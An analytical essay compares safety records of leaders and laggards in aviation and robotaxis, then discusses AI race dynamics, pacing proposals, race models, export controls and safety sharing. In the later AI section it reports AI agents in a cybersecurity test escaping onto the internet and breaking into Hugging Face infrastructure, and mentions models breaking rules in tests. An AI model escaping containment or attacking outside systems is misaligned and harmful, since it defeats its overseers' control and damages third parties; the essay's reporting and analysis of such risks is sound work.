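The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service years ahead of any American rival. In 1954 two Comets broke up in flight within three months of each other, killing everyone on board. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure to imitate repeated flights, and found that the metal cracked far sooner than the plane's designers had expected. A public inquiry made the findings available to everyone, including de Havilland's competitors. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, had a thicker skin and a structure designed to stop cracks from spreading.

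This case seems to fit the claim that reaching a capability later can be safer. De Havilland was working at the limit of what anyone knew, and Boeing came later with more knowledge, some of it from de Havilland's accidents. But not all of Boeing's caution came from the Comet, since Boeing had already built large jet bombers and its airliner prototype first flew in July 1954, before the inquiry.

The main accident statistics start too late to include those crashes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) begins in 1958 and sorts Western-built airliners into four generations. Its latest ten-year averages for each are:

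| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

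At the accident rate of first-generation jets, the 35.2 million flights in 2025 would have had about 86 fatal accidents, but Airbus counts three. That count excludes a fourth, the June crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

Today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the 707, so performance across the table is roughly comparable in that respect. Manufacturers and airlines used what they learned to make flying safer and cheaper, and people responded by flying much more. There were nearly 20 times as many flights in 2025 as in 1965. The extra flying hasn't cancelled the safety gain. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), fatal accidents fell by about half between the last two decades, while departures rose by 22 percent.

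### How much of the improvement came from design

The table makes better design look more important than it was. The first generation's rate comes mostly from the 1970s, and the fourth's from the last ten years. In between, airlines trained crews to work together and to speak up about mistakes, regulators tightened their rules, and air traffic control improved. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

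Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because their figures cover the same ten years. The newer generation's accident rate is about 70 percent lower, although both flew under much the same rules and air traffic controllers. But airlines use the two generations differently. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. One was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter, and a newer design might not have prevented the collision. The other two were cargo aircraft more than 30 years old, so age and maintenance may matter as well as design.

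Particular kinds of accident give better evidence. Fourth-generation aircraft have computers that stop pilots from, for example, raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift. Fatal accidents in which the crew loses control in flight are 91 percent rarer in these aircraft than in the third generation. The computers were meant to prevent this kind of accident, so design probably explains much of the difference. Airbus has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

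The fourth generation of airliners, which became the safest, began with the Airbus A320, from a company that was then trying to catch up with Boeing. But the A320 had fatal crashes in France and India within its first four years. The current rate of 0.04 covers only accidents since 2016, so it reflects decades of experience with these aircraft and doesn't measure how safe they were when new. Boeing describes dramatic improvements in fatal accident rates during the first decade of jet travel, as we would expect if a new technology is most dangerous at the start.

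### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. The head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he would rather design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. A few months later American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

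The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on internal Boeing records, reports that the larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air.

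On 29 October 2018, false readings from this sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people.

The committee's staff found several decisions in which Boeing gave up some safety to save time or money:

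- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics.
- In 2013 managers rejected a computed airspeed display that would have let pilots check their instruments. They objected to its cost and to the risk that regulators would require simulator training.
- Later that year employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and training.
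- In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful MCAS that could act at lower speeds. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of how the system might fail. A few hours after the approval, it got permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

If regulators required simulator training, Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to pay the airline at least $1 million for each aircraft, or between $200 million and nearly $400 million in total.

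These decisions made airlines more likely to order the 737 MAX, because it would arrive soon and wouldn't require them to send pilots to a simulator, but they didn't make it fly better. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, performance is the chance of winning, so Boeing was trading safety for performance.

### A company that had the knowledge

Boeing was behind Airbus in offering a re-engined aircraft, but it didn't lack knowledge like the laggard in the race model. It had decades of experience and had already built a safer MCAS for a military refuelling tanker, the KC-46. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the differences:

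| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors supplying MCAS | At least two | One |
| Movement of the tail's stabilizer | Once per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, raised from 0.6 |
| How pilots could override it | Pull back on the controls | Carry out a separate emergency procedure |

Boeing also knew that pilots might respond too slowly. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told regulators, airlines or their pilots.

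Some of this knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it. The chief project engineer, who approved the more powerful MCAS, told the committee's staff he hadn't known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or what had happened in the simulator. The race model gives each developer a single level of knowledge, but in a large company one team may understand a danger while another makes a decision without knowing about it. Having more experts therefore doesn't necessarily lower the risk.

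Boeing could have built a safer version of the 737 MAX and didn't. The case therefore fits better with the evidence on risk compensation, and is a poor example of a laggard that didn't know how to build a safer product.

The 737 MAX crashes had causes besides competition. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. Regulators also grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery fires, although Boeing had designed it from scratch instead of hurrying to update an old model. Investigators later criticised Boeing's safety assumptions and the government's oversight of the 787. Oversight of the 737 MAX was weak too. By November 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

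The committee's Democratic staff wrote the 2020 report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The individual decisions are hard to dispute because Boeing's own emails and presentations record them. It is more debatable how much pressure from Airbus was to blame.

The accident rates are consistent with the criticism but can't settle it. Up to the end of 2025, Boeing gives these rates of fatal hull losses, meaning fatal accidents that destroyed an aircraft or damaged it beyond repair:

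| Aircraft | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |
| Previous generation of 737 | 11 | 0.08 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 |

The 737 MAX and the A320neo have had only three such losses between them. These rates imply about 7 million departures for the 737 MAX and 25 million for the A320neo. If the two were equally dangerous, chance would give the 737 MAX at least two of the three losses about one time in eight. The evidence from Boeing's records about what caused the crashes is therefore much stronger than the comparison of rates.

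Both fatal crashes of the 737 MAX happened in its first two years of service. Regulators let the plane fly again in November 2020, with its MCAS flight-control software now comparing two sensors, and it had no fatal crashes from then until the end of 2025. The same type of aircraft seems to have become much safer once Boeing applied what it already knew.

### Uber and Cruise behind Waymo

Google's driverless car project became Waymo, now the leading American robotaxi company. Uber started its own project in 2015, six years after Google. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car, a modified Volvo,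 was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, Smart Cities Dive reports, but the software kept reclassifying her and couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that Uber's design didn't account for jaywalking pedestrians.

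Uber had also removed some of the protection against such errors. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off while Uber's system was driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Streetsblog (2019) reports that five months before the crash, Uber had reduced its test drivers from two per car to one, and that its Arizona team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. The police concluded that the car's only operator had been watching a television show.

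Waymo, the leader, sued Uber, alleging that a former Google engineer had taken thousands of confidential files before he joined Uber. The companies settled in February 2018, a month before the crash, and Uber denied that its technology used Waymo's secrets. Even if it had, design files wouldn't have given Uber a safety plan or Waymo's years of experience testing cars.

These choices are consistent with a company rushing to catch up, but they don't establish that Uber made them for that reason. The investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture", which a leader could also have. It also isn't clear that Uber was matching Waymo's performance at higher risk. Avoiding pedestrians is a large part of driving, so a driverless car that fails at it is less capable as well as less safe. The race model treats capability and safety as separate, an assumption that suits weapons better than driverless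 cars.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, came closer to catching up with Waymo. By August 2023 both companies had permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

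Cruise had roughly caught up with Waymo in the service it could offer, but it wasn't ready for this kind of accident. Nobody knows whether Waymo's cars would have done better in the same position. Withholding information about an accident is a clearer failing, and it makes it harder for regulators and other companies to learn from it.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo expanded more cautiously. Its co-chief executive told reporters that the company had been aiming to use freeways since 2009. It first offered driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By then its employees and their guests had been taking such rides for more than a year, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). The company had also practiced handling rare dangers, such as speeding motorcyclists, on private tracks and in simulation.

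Waymo's safety figures are good. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. A later Waymo analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and finds 82 percent fewer injury crashes. These are the company's own comparisons with human drivers, so they can't show whether Waymo is safer than a rival offering the same service. They are also weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo carried the public only on city streets for most of the period.

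Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways on 11 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls by the end of the month, one without a fix yet.

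Years of driving on city streets hadn't fully prepared Waymo for freeways. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports a Waymo engineer's warning that collisions are more severe at higher speeds, and that construction and police activity can look different on freeways. Waymo went through a new break-in period when it took on this harder task, and it resumed service in July before it had solved the problem. A leader's experience may not protect it when it attempts something at the limit of its abilities.

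Waymo could still fall back on the safer option of serving passengers only on city streets, which is a good example of partial implementation. Staying off freeways has a drawback, because they are the quickest way to many airports. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes the safety expert Philip Koopman, who thinks airport trips account for a huge share of the value Waymo could gain. Waymo was also under some pressure to expand, because Amazon's Zoox and Uber were preparing rival robotaxis when it opened its freeway service. At the time, a California state senator warned that Waymo was taking a "tremendous risk" by trying to grow so quickly.

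### Choosing examples after the accident

In the debate over AI, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 737 MAX as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. The case is good evidence that such pressure can lead an expert company to neglect safety, but it doesn't show how often this happens, since we remember the 737 MAX because it crashed. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to list every aircraft that a manufacturer developed to answer a rival, including those that caused no trouble. The A320neo was also an older design with new engines, built for a competitive market, and its record is good so far.

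We also can't know what would have happened otherwise. Without the A320neo, Boeing might have gone ahead with its new small airliner, which might have been safer than the 737 MAX or had problems of its own, as the 787 did. Uber might have neglected safety even if it had been the leader.

Researchers can also fit each case to the theory afterwards. Boeing was behind in offering new engines, but hardly in knowledge of aircraft. Anyone who chooses between these descriptions after learning about the crashes can make the case support almost any view about catching up. In a fair test, one group of researchers would classify each company's knowledge and the pressure on it without seeing its accident record, and another group would count the accidents.

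### Learning from accidents

Airliners became safe partly because engineers could study so many crashes. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents since 1959, with more than 30,000 deaths on board. After nearly all of them, investigators could look for the cause while other aircraft kept flying. Aircraft designers used the Comet crashes, for example, to improve later aircraft. Developers couldn't learn from failure in this way if a technology's first serious failure were irreversible.

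They would have to learn from tests, near misses and smaller failures. Examples include Waymo's mistakes in construction zones and many of the incidents in which AI models have broken rules during tests. But small failures help only if people report them fully and act on them.

The 737 MAX had such a warning. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit worked out how to stop it. The captain reported some of the warnings he had seen but didn't mention using switches to stop MCAS, so the next crew didn't know about that fix, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's account of the Indonesian investigation. After that crew crashed, investigators quickly identified MCAS as a major factor, but airlines kept flying the 737 MAX for more than four months, until the second crash.

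## Whether to lead, slow down or help a rival catch up

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had found a way onto the internet and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Sharma recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). The incident did little damage, but Amodei urged every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them. A worried company could try to set an example while staying in the lead, slow down, or help its rivals become safer, but each of these can make a race more dangerous in some circumstances.

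### A careful developer at the front

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, so a careful company can reduce it by being one of the developers. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to hire people. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

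Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and notes that Amodei himself says a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

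In Gan's model of rival labs, if a third lab joins two that are already racing and behaves as they do, each lab raises capability research from 11 to 50 percent of its computing power. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 percent. To bring it back to about 53 percent, the newcomer would have to get all three labs to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5, which is a lot to expect from setting an example. But the comparison assumes there would otherwise be only two labs. If another company would have taken Anthropic's place, there might have been just as many labs in the race, and they might have been less careful.

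Some of Anthropic's staff have lost confidence in the strategy. Sharma reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, said AI companies were underinvesting in safety. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

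If every employee who worries about the risks left an AI company, its remaining decisions would fall to people who worry less. The case for staying depends on whether an employee makes the company more careful or mainly speeds it up. A safety researcher there can study the strongest models before anyone outside can, which matters a great deal if researchers can't learn the same things from weaker models. Someone who makes models more capable has a weaker case for staying.

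### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because he couldn't see what developers would do with the time. Models at that point could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so trying to solve their alignment problems felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from models about how AI goes wrong. In effect, he accepts the objection that researchers can learn this only from strong systems, and believes that developers now have such systems.

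His claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on how fast researchers learn, and he gives no figure for that. At Gan's illustrative rate, two years of research would remove about 87 percent of later hazard, but that rate is based on judgment rather than measurement.

Amodei was worried about the Hugging Face incident and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. His September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and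 that the other proposals depended on other people, including the US government, which would have to waive antitrust law.

In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's numbers, the delay's direct effect would be small. Six more weeks of safety research at the start would remove about 12 percent of one lab's later hazard, and if two equal rivals carried on as before, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent.

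Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. A wait wouldn't limit the size of each advance, so companies might make fewer, larger ones.

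Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because of China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". American tests of Chinese models give some support to the idea that Chinese developers are less careful about misuse. The tests give much less support to the idea that American companies have alignment under control, and the incidents of 2026 count against it.

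### What rivals and employees have agreed to

Many people in the industry had already asked for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Signing the statement does not commit anyone to slowing down. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

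Amodei's competitors welcomed his September essay. Sharma reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with it and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

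Musk's version would do much less to prevent loss of control. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. A company that keeps building stronger systems in private still has to control them, and outsiders get less warning of what they can do.

OpenAI said in August that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models after the incident, and it delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra. Hassabis's endorsement doesn't seem to have slowed Google much so far. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, though a company can release models often and still be careful with each one.

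### Governments and the charge of self-interest

President Trump rejected a slowdown, and so did China. The newsletter writer Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China had some reason to object, because according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, partly to make room for negotiating limits later. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

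On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and independent audits. It doesn't limit speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, but in Gan's model the labs then race harder, which cancels part of that reduction. If every lab devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, a common rule on speed would lower the probability of catastrophe to 4 percent.

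Many critics see commercial motives in Anthropic's calls to slow AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow everyone down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier appeal, in June, came days after the company had reportedly filed for the share sale. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticizes the November essay in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker. He argues that expensive rules would let the leading labs shut out newcomers, and that Amodei doesn't explain how to control the officials who would control AI.

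Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on which companies the limits apply to. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice commercial advantage. A limit on only the most capable models, such as Anthropic's 14-day rule, would hold back the leader while others catch up. Costly paperwork would favor large companies in either case. But a company can profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer. The critics have given good reasons for not letting Anthropic write the rules, but their arguments don't support the view that the present speed is safe.

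### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Companies have also written their own rules, some of which they can relax if a rival is careless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might similarly lower its required safeguards if a rival created a serious risk without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

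This reasoning holds up fairly well for misuse. A criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from one model gains little from a second model that is no better. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because every poorly controlled system adds another chance of disaster. Suppose each of three developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if it keeps its safeguards and a 5 percent chance if it drops them, independently of the others. The total risk is about 3 percent if all three keep their safeguards, 7 percent if one drops them and 14 percent if all three do, so each developer that follows the first adds nearly as much risk as the first did.

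A clause of this kind has little effect while rivals are far behind, since none of them has a comparable system. It matters once a follower catches up in capability but not in safety, for example by training on a leader's outputs. Companies that would otherwise have been careful then become less careful too. They could limit this by relaxing only their safeguards against misuse, and only for a capability that people can already get elsewhere.

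### Closing the gap, widening it or reducing enmity

Governments outside a race might also try to change the gap between the competitors. Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries should do when a capable laggard is ready to gamble on a dangerous weapon. Helping the laggard catch up might make it careful, while helping the leader get further ahead might make the laggard give up. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to build institutions that create trust and so reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying the weapon.

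In a worked example from Stafford and colleagues' race model, giving the hostile laggard the leader's knowledge, making the laggard's technology nearly useless, or lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 each cut the overall risk from 41 percent to 7 or 8 percent. But changing the gap is easier to get wrong than lowering enmity. Help that brings a hopeless laggard only part of the way may give it a reason to gamble for the first time. A bigger lead doesn't make a laggard give up if its weapons still work, and may only make it more desperate. Lower enmity never raises the risk in the model's calculations, provided that the players settle on the safest equilibrium, but it is hard to bring about. The United States and China have taken at least one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

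Spying might close the gap whatever governments decide. Stafford and colleagues expect that if great powers can no longer keep secrets from one another, hostile rivals will have equal knowledge and take fewer risks than they would if one were behind. But laggards that had been too weak to compete would become able to, and anyone with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly.

### Paying a laggard in knowledge

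Stafford and Trager propose that a leader could share some of its knowledge in return for the laggard staying out of the race. In their model, research can produce discoveries but can also cause failures that harm both sides. At some unknown level of knowledge, one side reaches a transformative AI that gives it a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research. The knowledge gap stays the same, and only the leader's research can cause failures. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

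Sharing knowledge with the laggard would work better than paying it to stop racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. After a single large payment, the laggard could resume the race. Regular payments would stop once the leader was too far ahead to be caught, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse them.

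When the stakes are high and even ordinary discoveries are valuable, both sides accept the bargain only if the gap between them is moderate. In one numerical example, they accept it if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries. Neither side needs perfect information about the other. Stafford and Trager argue that a serious secret research programme would need people and resources that the leader could probably detect, and that the leader could tolerate a little cheating.

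One precedent for sharing technology in exchange for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. Alliances explain part of this. Some critics also think that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

The bargain would be harder to apply to AI. A power station is quite different from a bomb, but the same AI model can repair or attack a hospital's software, so a leader can't easily share only the harmless uses. The laggard would also have to accept that its rival will reach the decisive technology first. A small company might agree to that in exchange for good models to sell, but China's reaction to Amodei's much milder proposal suggests that its government wouldn't.

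### Publishing every capability finding

Gan considers a much more radical kind of sharing, in which competing labs publish all their capability findings at once. Surprisingly, the labs would then slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes at least 0.083 of total hazard. Most of that threshold, 0.075, comes from the fear that a rival will win the commercial prize. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and the remaining 0.0025 comes from the wish to earn profits sooner.

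If all three labs work from the same published findings, none can get ahead, so there is no contest for the prize. Each lab's research then speeds up development a little for everyone and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the lab makes the same trade-off between speed and danger that a common rule would set. Removing only the contest would stretch development from 18 months to 55 and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. With full publication, development takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent.

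Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. Labs usually publish late, which brings back part of the contest. If secrecy let a lab finish three months before two equal rivals, its chance of winning would rise from 33 to about 38.5 percent. Labs also keep some research private, so they still have a reason to speed up. Foreign rivals can also read whatever domestic labs publish, which the model doesn't account for.

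The omission of foreign rivals is serious because a country that published nothing could combine everyone else's findings with its own secret work, giving it a good chance of taking the lead. The result therefore gives little support for a single company releasing its model. Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download their models, but that spreads a finished capability without stopping either company, or its rivals, from working on the next one in private.

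### Export controls

American export controls are meant to widen the gap by keeping the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China some powerful chips, and that Chinese developers can rent others in Southeast Asia. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI.

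Chinese AI labs stay close to American labs partly by learning from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American models, copy methods that American labs have already proven, or benefit from leaks. If American labs held back each new model for six more months, Chinese labs would go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people think. The argument is weaker where knowledge spreads through theft or conversation, since holding back a release wouldn't stop those.

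Whether the controls make the race safer depends first on how American companies use a longer lead. It lowers risk if they spend the extra time on safety, but they may use it to build stronger systems sooner. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Supporters of the controls could say in advance how many months of lead would be enough and what companies would do once they had it.

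The effect of the controls also depends on what China can do with the chips it has. China has little reason to take risks with its systems if the controls leave them too weak to win anything important. But if those systems can still do serious damage, the controls may produce a capable, frustrated laggard, the most dangerous kind in the race model. Researchers could look for early signs of this by checking whether Chinese developers cut safety testing when chips become scarcer.

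China's response could outweigh either effect. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. An overwhelming American lead could convince China that it was running out of time to act. NDTV notes that China could also take the less dramatic step of further restricting exports of the rare earths that American industry needs.

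Measures against distillation are easier to justify than limits on chips, because they prevent a kind of catching up that does little to make the follower more careful. The case for limiting chips is strongest if the United States has already decided to slow down and needs the time.

### Sharing safety methods

A leader can share some safety knowledge without helping its rivals build stronger systems. Accident reports, test results and methods for blocking dangerous requests mostly make existing systems safer. But better ways of training a model to follow instructions also make it more useful, so publishing them helps rivals compete.

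Stafford and colleagues found that, because of risk compensation, a modest safety advance is more likely to help between bitter rivals than between friendlier ones. Sharing such advances therefore tends to do the most good between bitter rivals, whose governments are least willing to share.

For today's AI companies, the main question is probably whether followers would use the safeguards that leaders share. If followers lack only the knowledge, publishing the methods should be enough. If they don't want to pay for safeguards, they will ignore the methods unless customers or regulators insist. Leaders could test this by publishing a cheap, well-documented method and checking how many followers have adopted it six months later.

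Which safety method the leader shares also matters, because so many followers release their weights. Users who download a model can run it without separate classifiers like Anthropic's, but they can't so easily restore information about biological threats that was filtered out of its training data. Filtering would be a good method to share first, since it also doesn't help the follower build a more powerful system.
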